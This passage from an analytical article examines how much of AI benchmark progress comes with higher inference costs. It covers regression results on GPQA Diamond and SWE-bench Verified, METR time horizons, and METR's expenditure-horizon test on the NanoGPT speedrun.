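In benchmarks with fixed tasks, unlike in METR's data, the tasks don't get longer. The human cost of doing them stays the same, so a rise in the price of running the whole benchmark raises the ratio of model cost to human cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running record-setting models grew by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a practice version of the AIME mathematics exam. Record scores on these tests did depend on spending more for the same work.

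A cost ratio can grow this fast and still be small. For models that were ever among the best value on GPQA Diamond, the median price of running the entire test was $0.08. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run on SWE-bench Verified, or only several dollars for each of the 500 tasks. The average price of a SWE-bench run across all the models in the data stayed about the same.

The researchers then estimated how much of the progress went together with higher prices. They fitted the trend in scores over time twice, first on its own and then with a control for the price of the run:

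logit(score) = α + βt

logit(score) = α + β′t + γ log(price)

Here logit(score) is the log-odds of the score, and t is time in years. If β′ is much smaller than β, much of the progress came from models that cost more to run. The table compares β and β′ for three groups of models. "Best value" models are those that no earlier model beat on both score and price, and "record" models had the highest score at their release. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

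| Benchmark | Models | Data points | β | β′ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Best value | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 39% |
| GPQA Diamond | Record | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best value | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 21 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 23% |

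The first row is the basis for the paper's conclusion that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond is associated with higher prices. The record models show no such effect, but seven data points are too few to separate the effect of time from that of price. On SWE-bench Verified, the reduction is smaller in the two larger groups. The paper compares the record trend of 1.00 with the price-adjusted trend of 0.89 for best-value models and finds the record trend 12% faster. Scores also improved at similar rates under every limit on the price of a run.

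The coding result agrees with the capped horizons in METR's data, but it is much less certain. With 13 best-value models, β has a standard error of 0.57, far more than the 0.21 difference between the two trends. The SWE-bench price data are so limited that, according to Gundlach and colleagues, they are consistent with no fall in the price of a given score.

The regressions also can't separate longer thinking from a better model. A larger network costs more per token and usually has better weights, so controlling for price removes part of the better model's effect as well as the effect of extra tokens. The 48% for GPQA Diamond is therefore not comparable to the 63% that Ord attributed to longer reasoning on the same test. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have improved coding and mathematics without directly raising inference costs. But when that training also teaches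 a model to write longer answers, controlling for price attributes part of the training's effect to spending.

### Horizons of up to 27 hours

METR's time horizons have kept growing since these studies. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that they double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

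If the cost of running a model had stayed at 3% of the human cost, a 27-hour task would cost about $97 at Ord's human rate of $120 an hour, compared with $3.60 for a one-hour task. That 27-fold increase would come entirely from the longer task, with no inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense. But the 3% figure comes from earlier models and may not hold for the newest ones on tasks of this length.

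We can't tell from the doubling time alone whether rising costs reflect more compute per task or longer tasks. As METR (2026) explains in its July post on costs, the time-horizon method doesn't fully specify the budget for tokens or other resources. This matters little if a model stops improving at far less than the cost of a human, but if it is still improving at that level of spending, a longer run could extend the horizon with the same weights.

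The scaffold and the tasks have also changed over the years. In January, METR (2026) moved to a new set of tasks and to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. Some early models, such as GPT-3, would have needed a substantially different scaffold to call tools. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, so the move did not create the trend. But the long-run trend compares whole systems at generous budgets, so it includes gains from the weights, longer runs and better scaffolds.

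Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always require the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may also help explain why the cost ratio fell with task length, since a 30-minute task that is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one may not need ten times as many tokens.

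### Where agents cost more than people

METR's July post uses the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which an agent still matches people who spend the same amount. The cost ratio at that budget is therefore 1.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes in 82 steps since May 2024. METR concluded from interviews with two of them and estimates by an AI judge that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

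Six models then worked on the code alone, starting from the 78th record. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The expenditure horizons were $2,300 for GPT-5.5, $3,300 for Opus 4.8, and zero for the two oldest models.

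If Opus 4.8 spent the whole $10,000, its 1.5% improvement cost about 2.7 times the $3,750 it would have cost in human work. For GPT-5.5 the ratio was about 4. Both ratios are far above 3%, largely because of the type of problem. METR's time-horizon tasks end when the agent has a correct solution. The speedrun has no end, and people had already found most of the easy improvements, so an agent can keep spending after it has run out of good ideas.

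Most of that bill was for experiments, not inference. The agents had constant access to 32 Nvidia H100 chips, and their experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. At that share, tokens would have cost $1,000 to $3,000 of a $10,000 run. METR considers its scaffold inefficient but doubts that cheaper experiments would change the expenditure horizons dramatically.

The experiment also helps explain the gains, because every model had the same scaffold and spending limit. Extra spending stopped helping GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 early on, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving into the thousands of dollars, by a roughly constant amount each time their spending doubled. The newer models' ability to benefit from a large budget therefore came from their weights, as it did in long runs on Terminal-Bench. The evidence is limited to one problem and a few long runs, and the improvements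 were small. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, and called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs".

The dollar values depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, the expenditure horizons would fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. At $10,000, they would rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

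The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test did not include newer models such as Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. The test also measured only agents working alone, while researchers usually work with them. By November, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled humans they tested on coding and optimization tasks. An expenditure horizon exists only if an agent's returns diminish faster than a human's. Once they no longer do, the agent's and human's curves stop crossing, and METR would instead compare the price of each further 1% improvement.
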